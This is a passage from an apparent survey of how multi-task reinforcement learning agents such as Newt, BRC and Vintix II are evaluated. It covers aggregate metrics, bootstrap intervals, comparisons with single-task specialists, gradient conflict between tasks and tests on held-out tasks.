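| C | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 |

| Measure | A | B | C | Best agent |
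|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.65 | 1.45 | 0.54 | B |
| Median | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.75 | C |
| Interquartile mean | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 | A |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.46 | A |

B has the highest mean because of its score on a single task. C has the highest median despite learning nothing on three tasks, because the median depends only on the middle of the sorted scores.

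The interquartile mean, or IQM, leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For C, the IQM is (0.0 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/4 = 0.60. The IQM uses more of the scores than the median does, and one extreme result can't dominate it. Researchers with several runs per task normally pool all the runs before removing the two quarters.

The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target, usually 1.0. Scores above the target count as equal to it, so B's 9.0 counts as 1.0. The gap is a sensible measure if the target is meaningful and exceeding it has little value. If the target is 1.0 and no score can exceed it, the gap is 1 minus the mean, so Newt's mean of 0.44 on MMBench gives a gap of 0.56.

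Agarwal and colleagues recommend the IQM and the optimality gap over the median and the mean, and Omi and colleagues use both. But the IQM is less suitable for judging a generalist, because an agent that fails completely on a quarter of its tasks can have the same IQM as one that does moderately well on those tasks. A researcher may need to know about those failures.

### How few runs can mislead

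Agarwal and colleagues studied how much published rankings depended on chance. They chose Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives agents only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, on each of 26 games. Most papers had trained each algorithm three or five times per game and reported the median score.

They trained five well-known algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times on every game, and also included a second version of DrQ with more standard settings. They then simulated small studies by repeatedly drawing a few of the 100 runs at random and recalculating the median.

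The medians varied widely and were also biased, so even the average over many small studies differed from the true value. Noise doesn't cancel out in a median as it does in a mean, because it can change which game is in the middle. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the one with 100 runs, while SPR's lead over the second version of DrQ was only 0.08. Reliably detecting a 25% improvement with medians took about 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took about 100. The IQM needed far fewer runs and had much less bias.

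Some comparisons were also unfair in a way that more runs would not fix. CURL's published score was the best of ten evaluations during training, while DER's came from the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result. DER also beat CURL when both were scored by the standard procedure, even though DER's published score was lower.

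Few laboratories can afford 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting a range of plausible values with every aggregate score. They calculate it with a stratified bootstrap:

1. For each task separately, draw as many scores as there are runs, allowing repeats. From scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, one draw might be 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8.
2. Calculate the aggregate measure, such as the IQM, from all the drawn scores.
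3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

A check of this method used 200 runs of DER to get a good approximation of the true score. Its intervals contained that score about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three.

Agarwal and colleagues then applied these methods to published results on several benchmarks:

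| Benchmark | Published claim | Result of the new analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | M-IQN is better than Rainbow | The intervals overlap heavily |
| DeepMind Control Suite, 6 tasks | Most new algorithms improve on an earlier one | Most do not consistently rank above the ones they claimed to beat |
| ProcGen, 16 games | UCB-DrAC is better than PLR | On a random game, UCB-DrAC has a 40–50% chance of doing better |

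One algorithm can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. With 5 to 15 runs, SPR had no statistically significant lead over DER, but more runs showed that SPR was better. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise calculating an interval for the difference between two algorithms when their separate intervals overlap.

These intervals estimate how much the results would vary if someone repeated the training on the same tasks. They don't include the variation from choosing different tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues also resampled the Atari games, the intervals became much wider.

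For generalists, researchers should resample whole training runs, because resampling each task separately could make the interval too narrow. Agarwal and colleagues studied agents trained on one game each, so a poor run in one game had no effect on the others. A generalist's scores all come from the same training run, so one bad run could lower many of them at once.

### Two averages for one MMBench agent

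Newt's overall score depends on whether every task or every domain counts equally, and this table shows the calculation:

| Domain | Tasks | Newt's score | Tasks × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 21 | 0.50 | 10.50 |
| DMControl Extended | 16 | 0.37 | 5.92 |
| Meta-World | 49 | 0.50 | 24.50 |
| ManiSkill3 | 36 | 0.69 | 24.84 |
| MuJoCo | 6 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| MiniArcade | 19 | 0.44 | 8.36 |
| Box2D | 8 | 0.33 | 2.64 |
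| RoboDesk | 6 | 0.38 | 2.28 |
| OGBench | 12 | 0.30 | 3.60 |
| Atari | 27 | 0.13 | 3.51 |
| **Total** | **200** | **3.84** | **87.35** |

Newt's average score is 0.44 over the 200 tasks (87.35/200) and 0.38 over the ten domains (3.84/10). The task average is higher mainly because Newt does well in the two largest domains, Meta-World and ManiSkill3, which have 43% of the tasks but account for 56% of the total score.

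The 0.44 is the expected score on a task picked at random from the 200, which suits a researcher who considers every task equally important. The 0.38 is the expected score after picking a domain at random and then a task within it. It suits someone more interested in how well the agent handles different kinds of problems. Neither predicts the score in an eleventh domain, because Hansen and colleagues didn't choose the ten at random.

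The two averages can also move in opposite directions. If a new version of Newt gained 0.10 on every Meta-World task but scored zero on all 27 Atari games, its task average would rise from 0.437 to 0.444, while its domain average would fall from 0.384 to 0.381. Anyone who saw only the task average would conclude that the agent had improved and miss that it could no longer play any of the Atari games.

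Newt's actual training shows a milder version of this. Between 20 million and 100 million steps, its score rose from 0.32 to 0.50 in Meta-World and from 0.52 to 0.69 in ManiSkill3, but fell from 0.42 to 0.38 in RoboDesk and from 0.14 to 0.13 in Atari. The overall average still rose considerably, so the lack of improvement in Atari is visible only in the domain scores.

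## Comparing one generalist with many specialists

Newt's average of 0.44 on MMBench measures how well one agent performed on 200 tasks, but it doesn't show whether training on them together helped. To find out, researchers need to compare Newt with specialists that each train on one task but otherwise match it, ideally using the same algorithm, number of environment steps per task and starting demonstrations. If the generalist scored higher, learning some tasks must have helped with others. If it scored lower, the tasks may have interfered with one another, or the network may have been too small or trained too little for so many tasks.

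### Generalists that learned from recordings

DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, learned more than 600 tasks by imitation. According to Hansen and colleagues, it trained on more than 63 million demonstrations from simulated environments. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* calls Gato's performance on control tasks suboptimal.

TD-MPC2, Newt's predecessor, learned 80 tasks with 12 different bodies in 2023. It used offline reinforcement learning on 545 million recorded steps. Specialist agents had produced the recordings, so researchers had to train one for each task before training the generalist.

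Nauman and colleagues later trained an agent called BRC on the same 80 tasks. It scored nearly 20% higher when it gathered its own experience than when it learned from recordings. The largest version, with a billion weights, needed about 64,000 steps per task to match TD-MPC2's final score, whereas TD-MPC2 had about 6 million recorded steps per task. TD-MPC2 may not have needed all of its recordings, so the real difference could be smaller.

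### How Newt learns

Newt adapts TD-MPC2 to learning by acting. Its encoder produces 512 numbers, called a latent state, and its world model predicts the next latent state rather than the next image or set of sensor readings. This takes less computation, and the model doesn't have to reproduce details that don't affect the reward.

To train the model, Newt takes a short sequence from its stored experience, encodes the first observation and predicts what follows from the recorded actions. Training reduces three kinds of error:

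- the difference between each predicted latent state and the one the encoder produces from the real observation;
- the error in the predicted reward;
- the error in the predicted value, which covers all later rewards.

Each step further into the future counts half as much as the one before, because predictions become less reliable. The encoder could make the first error zero by giving every situation the same latent state, but then the model couldn't predict rewards or values.

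When Newt plans, it scores each possible sequence of three actions with this formula:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³V

The first three terms are the predicted rewards, and V is the predicted value of the situation after the third action. Suppose one sequence makes the walker lunge forward, with a reward of 0.9 at each step, but leaves it toppling, with a value of 5. Another earns 0.6 at each step but leaves it balanced, with a value of 40. With γ = 0.99, the scores are about 7.5 and 40.6, so Newt chooses the second sequence, though without V it would choose the first.

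Newt uses its demonstrations in four ways:

1. Before it starts acting, it trains the world model and the policy on them for 200,000 updates. At this stage, the policy only learns to copy.
2. Early in training, its planner stays close to the actions that the copied policy suggests. The value estimates are still poor at that point, and planning freely would do worse than copying. Newt gradually removes this restriction between 2 million and 12 million steps.
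3. Half the data in every later update comes from the demonstrations, so the agent keeps seeing successful behaviour.
4. The policy continues to receive a penalty for differing from recorded actions. These include actions that Newt's own planner chose, so the policy also learns from the planner.

Hansen and colleagues tested pretraining, the extra weight on demonstrations and the copying penalty separately. Each helped, and combining them worked best. Planning also helped a lot, except in MuJoCo, where the policy did better without it.

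They also tested how long Newt could act without new observations by having it plan up to 48 steps ahead, 16 times the length it trained on, and carry out the whole plan. In four tasks, including walking and landing-craft control, it retained an average of 44% of its normal performance after 16 steps and 24% after 48. It did better in four others, mostly involving handling objects, where it retained 60% after 24 steps. Newt has clearly learned something about how these tasks work, but it still depends heavily on frequent observations.

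### Newt and other agents trained on all 200 tasks

Hansen and colleagues compared Newt with a behaviour-cloning agent, which only copies the demonstrations, and with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and FastTD3. PPO learns from recent experience and then discards it. FastTD3 stores its experience for reuse and is designed for many simulations running at once. Newt, PPO and FastTD3 each trained for 100 million steps across all the tasks.

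Newt learned faster and reached the highest overall score, mainly because of its lead in DMControl, DMControl Extended, ManiSkill3 and MiniArcade. PPO did poorly even after tuning roughly doubled its score. The tuned version had 3.5 million weights, while Newt had 20 million.

The comparison shows that Newt is a strong system for this benchmark, but it can't show how much the world model helps. Hansen and colleagues don't list demonstrations among their changes to PPO and FastTD3, so Newt probably started with information the other two lacked. Newt may also lose its lead, since another agent, MR.Q, has already matched or beaten it in several domains in shorter training runs by Obando-Ceron and colleagues.

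### Newt and 200 specialists

The specialists were separate TD-MPC2 agents, one per task. Hansen and colleagues measured their scores when the specialists had together taken as many steps as Newt, and again after much longer training. At the first measurement, after 100 million steps in total, each specialist had taken 500,000 steps on its task, which was also Newt's average per task.

| Domain | Newt, 20M | Specialists, 20M | Newt, 100M | Specialists, 100M | Gap at 100M | Specialists, 1B |
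|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMControl | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| DMControl Extended | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Meta-World | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| ManiSkill3 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| MuJoCo | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| MiniArcade | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.94 |
| Box2D | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
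| RoboDesk | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| OGBench | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Atari | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| **All 200 tasks** | **0.31** | **0.38** | **0.44** | **0.65** | **0.21** | **0.80** |

After 20 million steps, Newt led in four domains, by a wide margin in DMControl and ManiSkill3 but by only 0.02 in DMControl Extended and 0.01 in Atari. Newt's published overall score of 0.31 is lower than the average of its domain scores, which is 0.34 when weighted by the number of tasks. The specialists' overall lead at this stage may therefore have been closer to 0.04 than 0.07.

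By 100 million steps, Newt trailed in all ten domains. The average gap was 0.21 with tasks weighted equally and 0.27 with domains weighted equally. The second figure is larger because Newt was furthest behind in some of the domains with the fewest tasks. The gap averaged about 0.41 in the four smallest domains (MuJoCo, RoboDesk, Box2D and OGBench), compared with 0.14 in the four largest.

The shared network may do better on tasks in a large domain because it can learn from more related tasks. These tasks also supply more of the training data, so the network may have adapted to them at the expense of tasks in smaller domains. Neither explanation fits Atari well, because the gap there is small mainly due to the specialists' low scores.

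The specialists reached 0.80 with about ten times as much experience, so their score shows how much room for improvement Newt has, but not how much joint training lowered its performance.

### Demonstrations, updates and network size

The systems in the table differ in more than the number of tasks. Newt also had demonstrations, which the specialists lacked, and these gave it an advantage, especially early on. Its lead in DMControl and ManiSkill3 at 20 million steps could therefore come from the demonstrations rather than from learning tasks together. Specialists with the same demonstrations would probably have done better, so the gap at 100 million steps may understate how much joint training reduces performance.

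The demonstrations also came from the fully trained specialists. Most of these had trained for 5 million steps and the Atari ones for 10 million, or about 1.1 billion in total. Newt itself trained for 100 million steps, but it could not have learned this way without the specialists' much longer training. Researchers without specialists would need another source of demonstrations.

Other differences may have held Newt back. It made 0.075 updates per environment step, or 7.5 million in total, which is 37,500 per task if divided equally. A single-task agent that made one update per step would make 500,000. Newt's large batches partly compensate for this. Hansen and colleagues note that Newt's update rate, batch size and layer sizes differ from TD-MPC2's usual settings, but they don't list the specialists' settings.

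Newt's 20 million weights were also shared across 200 tasks, an average of 100,000 per task. In tests with 2 million to 80 million weights, larger networks and batches helped up to a point. Newt's memory held only 10 million steps, or about 50,000 per task, so by the end of training Newt had discarded around 90% of its experience.

Joint training did not clearly save computing time either. Newt trained for 4.6 days on two RTX 5090 graphics cards, or about 220 card-hours. A specialist took about 6 hours for 5 million steps, so 200 specialists with 500,000 steps each would need about 120 card-hours if training time is proportional to the number of steps. A single agent is still easier to store and can serve as a starting point for new tasks.

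A cleaner test would train Newt itself on individual tasks, with the same demonstrations and settings. Training it only on the 49 Meta-World tasks would also help show whether its difficulties there come from training on the other 151 tasks.

### How one task can interfere with another

Suppose a walker must learn to run forward and backward using a network with only two weights. For each task, the training algorithm calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the weights to reduce the error. Say the change is (3, 1) for running forward and (−2, 2) for running backward.

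The dot product shows whether these changes agree: 3 × (−2) + 1 × 2 = −4. The negative result means they conflict, so a small step along either change helps its own task and hurts the other. Their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths, is about −0.45, on a scale from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

An agent trained on both tasks might apply the average change, (0.5, 1.5). For a small step, the benefit to each task is proportional to the dot product of this average with the change computed from that task alone. The dot product is 3 for running forward and 2 for running backward, so both tasks improve. If the two changes had been at right angles, with no conflict, the dot products would have been 5 and 4.

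Conflict does more damage when one task has larger rewards. If running forward calls for a change ten times as large, (30, 10), the average becomes (14, 6). The benefit to running backward is then −2 × 14 + 2 × 6 = −16, so the agent gets worse at it. Putting rewards on a common scale keeps the task with larger rewards from dominating, but the two tasks still call for conflicting changes.

A method called PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each change before averaging. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, give the formula:

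g′ = g − (g · h / |h|²) h, used only when g · h is negative

Here, g is the change for one task and h the change for the other. In the example with large rewards, it turns (−2, 2) into (−0.8, 2.4) and (30, 10) into (20, 20).

| Case | Average change | Benefit to running forward | Benefit to running backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar rewards | (0.5, 1.5) | 3 | 2 |
| Forward rewards much larger | (14, 6) | 480 | −16 |
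| The same, with PCGrad | (9.6, 11.2) | 400 | 3.2 |

Sharing a network can also help. If the second task called for (2, 2) instead of (−2, 2), the average would be (2.5, 1.5) and the benefit to running forward would be 9. Whether joint training helps overall depends on how often, over millions of updates, the tasks call for similar changes to the network.

### Where conflicts arise

Joshi and colleagues studied interference between tasks using MTBench, which contains 50 Meta-World tasks for one robot arm and 20 obstacle-course tasks for one four-legged robot. They used a version of PPO with separate policy and value networks, and found that the tasks' gradients conflicted mainly in the value network.

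This is plausible because tasks can require similar movements but have very different rewards. To test it, they removed the value network and evaluated the agent's actions directly from the rewards in complete episodes. On the 50 arm tasks, the success rate rose from 63% to 74%. However, keeping the value network and giving each task its own output layer also produced 74%, so removing value estimates isn't the only solution. The best design, MOORE, reached 79%. It processes each observation with several small networks, encourages them to produce different descriptions, and combines the descriptions differently for each task.

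PCGrad did not help on the 50 tasks. Its success rate was 60%, and its uncertainty range overlapped with that of ordinary PPO. It ran a third as many simulations in parallel, so the comparison isn't exact. On the easier obstacle courses, ordinary PPO covered 80.4% of the route on average and PCGrad 80.6%.

With only ten robot-arm tasks, ordinary PPO succeeded about 87% of the time, and the more complex designs were no better. The drop to 63% with 50 tasks may be partly due to interference between tasks, but the additional tasks could also be harder. Each run had a billion steps in total, so the agent with 50 tasks got a fifth as much training on each task as the agent with ten.

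Even so, that was 20 million steps per task, 40 times as many as in MMBench. This helps explain why PPO looks much stronger in MTBench. PPO discards old experience, so it needs a lot of new data, which MTBench can supply quickly by running up to 24,576 simulations at once.

### Generalists that beat specialists

BRC's result was very different from Newt's. Nauman and colleagues trained it on several groups of tasks, including 20 from HumanoidBench, in which a simulated humanoid with dexterous hands walks, sits, climbs stairs and handles objects. The jointly trained agent matched the best specialists with about half as many steps per task and 40 times fewer updates. It needed so few updates because each one covered all 20 tasks at once. Each update also used a batch about four times the usual size, so the reduction in data processed was probably closer to tenfold.

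The comparison is cleaner than Newt's in that Nauman and colleagues also trained BRC on single tasks, kept its settings the same and used no demonstrations. Across their groups of tasks, the jointly trained version did as well as or better than the single-task version on average.

They also tested whether training on more tasks improved performance on the original ones. They trained agents on three, six or nine humanoid tasks and compared their scores on the same three. Scores rose with the number of training tasks, especially in the largest networks. Because the scored tasks stayed the same, the rise can't be due to adding easier tasks to the average.

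BRC's advantage on Atari is less convincing. Across 26 games, the generalist's mean human-normalised score was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the specialists, but it outscored them on only 11. Boxing, where it scored 45.1 against the specialist's −0.1, accounts for about 0.14 of the 0.18 difference. The published table also lists the same specialist score for Ms. Pac-Man and Kung Fu Master, so one may be an error.

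Network size is one likely reason for BRC's better results. Its standard value network has about 256 million weights, or 13 million per task in the 20-task group. Gradient conflicts became less common as the network grew. Agents trained on a single task stopped improving at around 64 million weights, while the generalist kept improving beyond 250 million. BRC could also store up to a million steps per task, 20 times as many as Newt.

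A low update rate is a less likely explanation for Newt's deficit, because BRC with 20 tasks made about 0.1 updates per environment step, close to Newt's 0.075.

Most of the groups also used a single body. Nauman and colleagues found that tasks with the same body usually helped one another, while results for mixed bodies varied. But sharing a body can't fully explain the difference from Newt, which trailed its specialists even in Meta-World and RoboDesk, each of which uses one robot for all its tasks.

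### Shared physics as an explanation

*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents with world models should benefit most from training on many tasks together. A humanoid needs different actions for walking and crawling, but its body obeys the same physics in both. The two tasks may therefore give a policy conflicting training signals, but both provide useful data for a world model, which predicts how the body moves.

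They express this with a simple calculation. Let D be the experience needed to learn the body's physics, R the experience needed to learn one task's rewards and K the number of tasks:

- with a shared world model, the total is D + K × R;
- if nothing is shared, the total is K × (D + R).

If D is 900,000 steps and R is 100,000, nine tasks take 1.8 million steps with a shared model and 9 million without one. As the number of tasks K grows, the shared model's average steps per task approach R.

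The second formula assumes that agents without a world model can't share anything useful between tasks, which is the worst case. BRC has no world model and still benefited from joint training, so the real difference is probably smaller. The first formula also leaves out the experience needed to discover good behaviour, which can be hard to find even when the physics is known.

To test the idea, Liu and colleagues built EZ-M, an agent that uses a world model to search through possible actions. They trained it on one, four or nine humanoid tasks and compared its average score on the same eight tasks. The score rose with the number of tasks trained together. They say the total step budget was the same in each case. If all the tasks shared one million steps, the agent trained on nine tasks did better despite far less practice on each. If each task had its own million steps, that agent had nine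 times as much data about the body as the agent trained on one task, and the result is less surprising.

EZ-M has only 16 million weights but outperformed BRC on most of the humanoid tasks, so a very large network is not always necessary. BRC did better at a difficult sitting task. When Liu and colleagues removed parts of EZ-M, performance fell most without the separate stores of experience for each task, which keep every task in the training data. The gradients for walking and running also agreed more in EZ-M than in BRC, as one would expect if the shared physics helped.

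The argument depends on tasks sharing the same physics, and Liu and colleagues warn that the benefits may shrink when the bodies differ. Newt also has a world model, but it has to learn the physics of many robots and the rules of Atari games.

### When more tasks lower the score

The 160 tasks in *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* come from Meta-World, the DeepMind Control Suite and MuJoCo, so they are closer in variety to MMBench's. The agents learned from recordings. The paper reports that a standard agent with 173 million weights scored 88 out of 100 when trained on 10 tasks, 76 when trained on 80 and 72 when trained on 160.

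As tasks were added, scores fell fastest up to about 40 tasks, and gradients agreed less. Beyond 40, gradient agreement barely changed but scores kept falling slowly, so conflict between gradients can't be the only cause of the decline. Enlarging the standard network beyond about 20 million weights helped little. This result contrasts with BRC's, but the two agents differ in their architecture, their data and what they learn to predict.

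The study's own agent, M3DT, adds "experts" to a shared network. These are smaller parts of the network that each train on a few tasks. Training has three stages:

1. The shared network trains on all the tasks, but stops when gradient conflicts reach their peak.
2. Each expert trains on its own group of tasks while the shared network stays fixed.
3. A router learns how much to use each expert in a given situation, while everything else stays fixed.

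With 40 experts, each responsible for about four tasks, M3DT scored 78 across all 160 tasks, compared with 72 for a standard network of almost the same size. Grouping the tasks at random still gave 77, so most of the gain did not depend on grouping similar tasks. Training all the parts together from the start again gave about 72. M3DT therefore recovered some of the lost performance by making parts of the generalist more like specialists.

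## Testing on tasks the agent has not seen

The scores compared so far for Newt, BRC and M3DT come from tasks they were trained on. A generalist agent could do well on 200 training tasks and still do no better than an untrained network on a new one. To check for this, researchers leave some tasks out of training and test the agent on them afterwards.

These tests can measure zero-shot competence, which is how well an agent performs a new task before any training on it, or faster learning, which is how much less practice it needs than an agent that starts from scratch. An agent can be good at either without being good at the other. For example, an agent that knows a lot about how a robot arm moves but doesn't understand a new instruction may fail at first and then improve quickly.

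### How new a task is

Held-out tests also differ in how far they move from the training tasks:

| What is new | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| The level | A platform game with a different layout | The rules, the controls and the kind of goal |
| The goal | A robot arm must push a puck to a different spot | The body, the objects and the physics |
| The task | An arm that has learned to open drawers must lock a door | The simulator and often the body |
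| The domain | An agent trained only on robots must play an Atari game | Little beyond the format of its inputs and outputs |

Tests further down the table are usually harder, but a new level with an unfamiliar obstacle can be harder than a new task that closely resembles an old one.

*Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) tests different kinds of change separately, which helps researchers see which kind causes an agent to fail. Its agents control heating and cooling in 6,000 simulated buildings, 1,000 for each of six types. One test keeps the building and changes the reward, for instance by adding a penalty for using energy. Another keeps the reward and changes the climate or the building's walls and insulation. A third changes which equipment the agent controls, and a fourth moves the agent to a different type of building.

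Taboga and colleagues call moving an agent to another type of building "cross-domain". All their buildings run in one simulator with the same thermodynamics, so in MMBench's terms the move is closer to giving the agent a new body in a known domain. Tests labelled "cross-domain" can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

Researchers should choose the held-out tasks before training and leave them out of everything that shapes the agent, including demonstrations and hyperparameter tuning. They also need to train a second agent from scratch on the held-out tasks, for the same number of steps. Without this comparison, high scores on easy tasks could be mistaken for successful transfer.

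### Procgen and memorised levels

Sticky actions made it harder for Atari agents to memorise a sequence of moves, but the agents still trained and tested on the same levels. To deal with this, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. It has 16 games, and a program generates their levels from random numbers. A researcher can train an agent on a fixed set of levels and then test it, with no further training, on other levels from the same generator.

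Cobbe and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps each on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. With small sets, the agents did much better on their training levels than on new ones in almost every game. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, once the set was large enough, adding more levels also improved scores on the training levels, even though the agent saw each one less often. Perhaps the agent could no longer rely on memorizing levels and had to learn how to play the game.

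Another experiment showed how misleading training scores can be. Cobbe and colleagues gave agents the levels in a fixed order, as many video games do. The agents got steadily further, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

For a standard test at the harder of two difficulty settings, Cobbe and colleagues recommended training an agent on 500 levels of a game and testing it on the full range of levels. This measures zero-shot competence only on new levels of a game the agent has trained on.

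### Newt on 20 held-out tasks

MMBench's 20 held-out tasks come next in the table. Hansen and colleagues trained a separate copy of the finished Newt agent on each task, without demonstrations, using five seeds. For comparison, they trained the same kind of agent from scratch.

| Agent | Score before training on the task | Score after 100,000 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newt, trained on 200 other tasks | 0.192 | 0.868 | 0.676 |
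| Trained from scratch | 0.013 | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The pretrained agent started 0.179 ahead and finished 0.388 ahead, so it also gained more from the same amount of practice. This is good evidence that it learned faster.

The evidence for zero-shot competence is much weaker. The average score of 0.192 is clearly better than an untrained network's, but it is low. The agent could have got this average by making a little progress on all 20 tasks, or by almost solving four and failing at the rest.

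Newt's 0.868 on new tasks is not directly comparable to its 0.44 average on the training tasks, because each copy had only one new task to learn and could use the whole network for it. The held-out tasks may also be somewhat easier. After 100,000 steps each, the single-task specialists averaged 0.38 on the 200 training tasks, while the agents that learned the held-out tasks from scratch averaged 0.48. However, the two groups of agents had different settings, so this is only weak evidence.

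Pretraining reduces total training only if it saves more steps on new tasks than it uses. If it saves 400,000 steps on each new task, Newt would need 250 new tasks to make up for its 100 million steps of pretraining. This doesn't count the specialists' much longer training for the demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues have published the trained agent, so other researchers' tasks can count toward the total.

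### What happens when the instruction says "cube"

Newt was trained on only 200 instructions, and a held-out task usually comes with a new one. Hansen and colleagues tested how much the wording matters on ten unseen tasks in which a robot arm had to push or pick up an unfamiliar object. They first named the object correctly in the instruction, then replaced its name with "cube", which was wrong but familiar from training. Newt had 100 attempts at each task and no further training.

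| Task | Success with the correct name | Success with "cube" |
|---|---|---|
| Push the object | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| Pick up the object | 10.5% | 0% |

The pushing result shows that the agent already had some of the skill it needed. The objects and physics were the same in both versions, so the unfamiliar word must have caused most of the failures. A researcher who saw only the 0.3% might conclude that the agent could not push new objects at all.

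But the familiar word made picking worse, for reasons that are not established. "Pick cube" may have triggered a grasp that suits a cube but fails on other shapes, whereas a push works on almost anything. The correct names might also have made the instruction more like the one for a different training task, such as picking up a screwdriver.

Hansen and colleagues used the correct names in all their other transfer experiments. This was fairer than picking the best wording for each task after seeing the results, which would amount to tuning on the test. They consider language a bottleneck for new tasks and suggest training with more varied instructions. Without such training, Newt's zero-shot score partly measures how well it handles new words.

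### MR.Q and Newt on 28 held-out tasks

In June 2026, Obando-Ceron and colleagues ran a similar test with Newt and MR.Q, which learns to predict what will happen next but doesn't plan with its predictions. Both agents trained on 200 tasks for 10 million steps, then on each of 28 held-out tasks for up to 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Before training on the task | After 100,000 steps | After 200,000 steps |
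|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Newt | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

MR.Q led Newt throughout, by 0.04 before either agent had practised and by 0.07 at the end, so more than half of its final lead was there before practice. During practice the two learned at nearly the same speed, with MR.Q gaining 0.49 and Newt 0.46.

MR.Q's lead is too small to show which agent transfers better. It finished ahead on 17 of the 28 tasks, and if each task were a coin toss, it would win at least that many about 17% of the time. All the fine-tuning runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the pretraining were repeated. The comparison also covers only pretrained agents. If MR.Q learns these tasks faster from scratch too, some of its advantage does not come from transfer.

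Newt's scores here look far worse than those Hansen and colleagues reported, but the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison:

| | Hansen and colleagues | Obando-Ceron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100 million steps | 10 million steps |
| Average practice per training task | 500,000 steps | 50,000 steps |
| Held-out tasks | 20 | 28 |
| Newt before training on the task | 0.192 | 0.09 |
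| Newt after 100,000 steps | 0.868 | 0.48 |

Newt's 0.48 in the later test happens to equal the score of the agent trained from scratch in the earlier one. The later test may have harder tasks, so the equal scores don't show that 10 million steps of pretraining are worthless. To measure the effect of longer pretraining, researchers would have to test both versions of Newt on the same held-out tasks.

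### Adapting without changing any weights

Newt and MR.Q learn a new task by changing their weights. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin et al., 2026) describes an agent that keeps its weights fixed and adapts using its recent experience. This is called in-context reinforcement learning, and it works much as a language model can pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt.

The agent learned from 710 million recorded steps in 209 tasks across ten domains, including Meta-World, driving, two-handed manipulation and the heating of buildings. To make the recordings, Polubarov and colleagues used a skilled "demonstrator" for each task and added varying amounts of noise to its actions, so the data contain both good and bad attempts. They also recorded what the demonstrator would have done in each situation.

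In training, the network receives one situation and a shuffled collection of other steps from the same task, each with its observation, action and reward. It has to predict the demonstrator's action in that situation. The input does not identify which of several similar tasks this is, so the network has to infer it from the collection.

There may be several good actions, and their average can be a bad one. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, the average steers straight into it. Vintix II therefore starts from a random number x₀ and moves it towards an action in small steps. During training, the network sees a point on the way to the demonstrator's action a:

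xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + ta, where t runs from 0 to 1.

It learns to predict the direction from x₀ to a, which is a − x₀. If x₀ is −0.4 and a is 0.6, the halfway point is 0.1 and the correct direction is 1.0. Different random starts can lead to different good actions, such as left and right.

Polubarov and colleagues kept 46 tasks out of training and tested the agent on them in two ways. In the first test, they showed it 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the demonstrator scores 100%, the agent reached 102% in driving, 100% in classic control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains about energy use in buildings. On five unseen Meta-World tasks, it scored 8.2% higher than REGENT, an earlier agent that also uses demonstrations.

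These results are impressive for an agent whose weights never change, but they don't show that it could do the tasks without demonstrations. In Meta-World, the agent had seen 2,500 steps of expert data, or 25 complete demonstrations of the task.

In the second test, the agent started without demonstrations and had to gather its own experience. The first steps measure zero-shot competence, and later episodes measure how quickly the agent learns from its own attempts. It did about as well as it had with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains, but worse in Meta-World and two-handed manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such agents use information well but are still poor at exploring to find it.

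The result in the other eight domains may also reflect how similar the held-out tasks were to the training tasks. In MuJoCo, for example, the held-out tasks were variations with altered parameters. An agent may need to adapt little to such tasks, with or without demonstrations.

Polubarov and colleagues also corrected a flaw in earlier tests. REGENT and the first Vintix were trained and tested on Meta-World tasks in which the goal moved to a new position at every restart. The agents had therefore seen a great many positions in training, possibly including some very close to those in the test. For Vintix II, each goal stayed in place, and the training and test positions did not overlap. On familiar tasks with new goal positions, Vintix II reached 85% without demonstrations.

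### Unseen tasks in MMBench2

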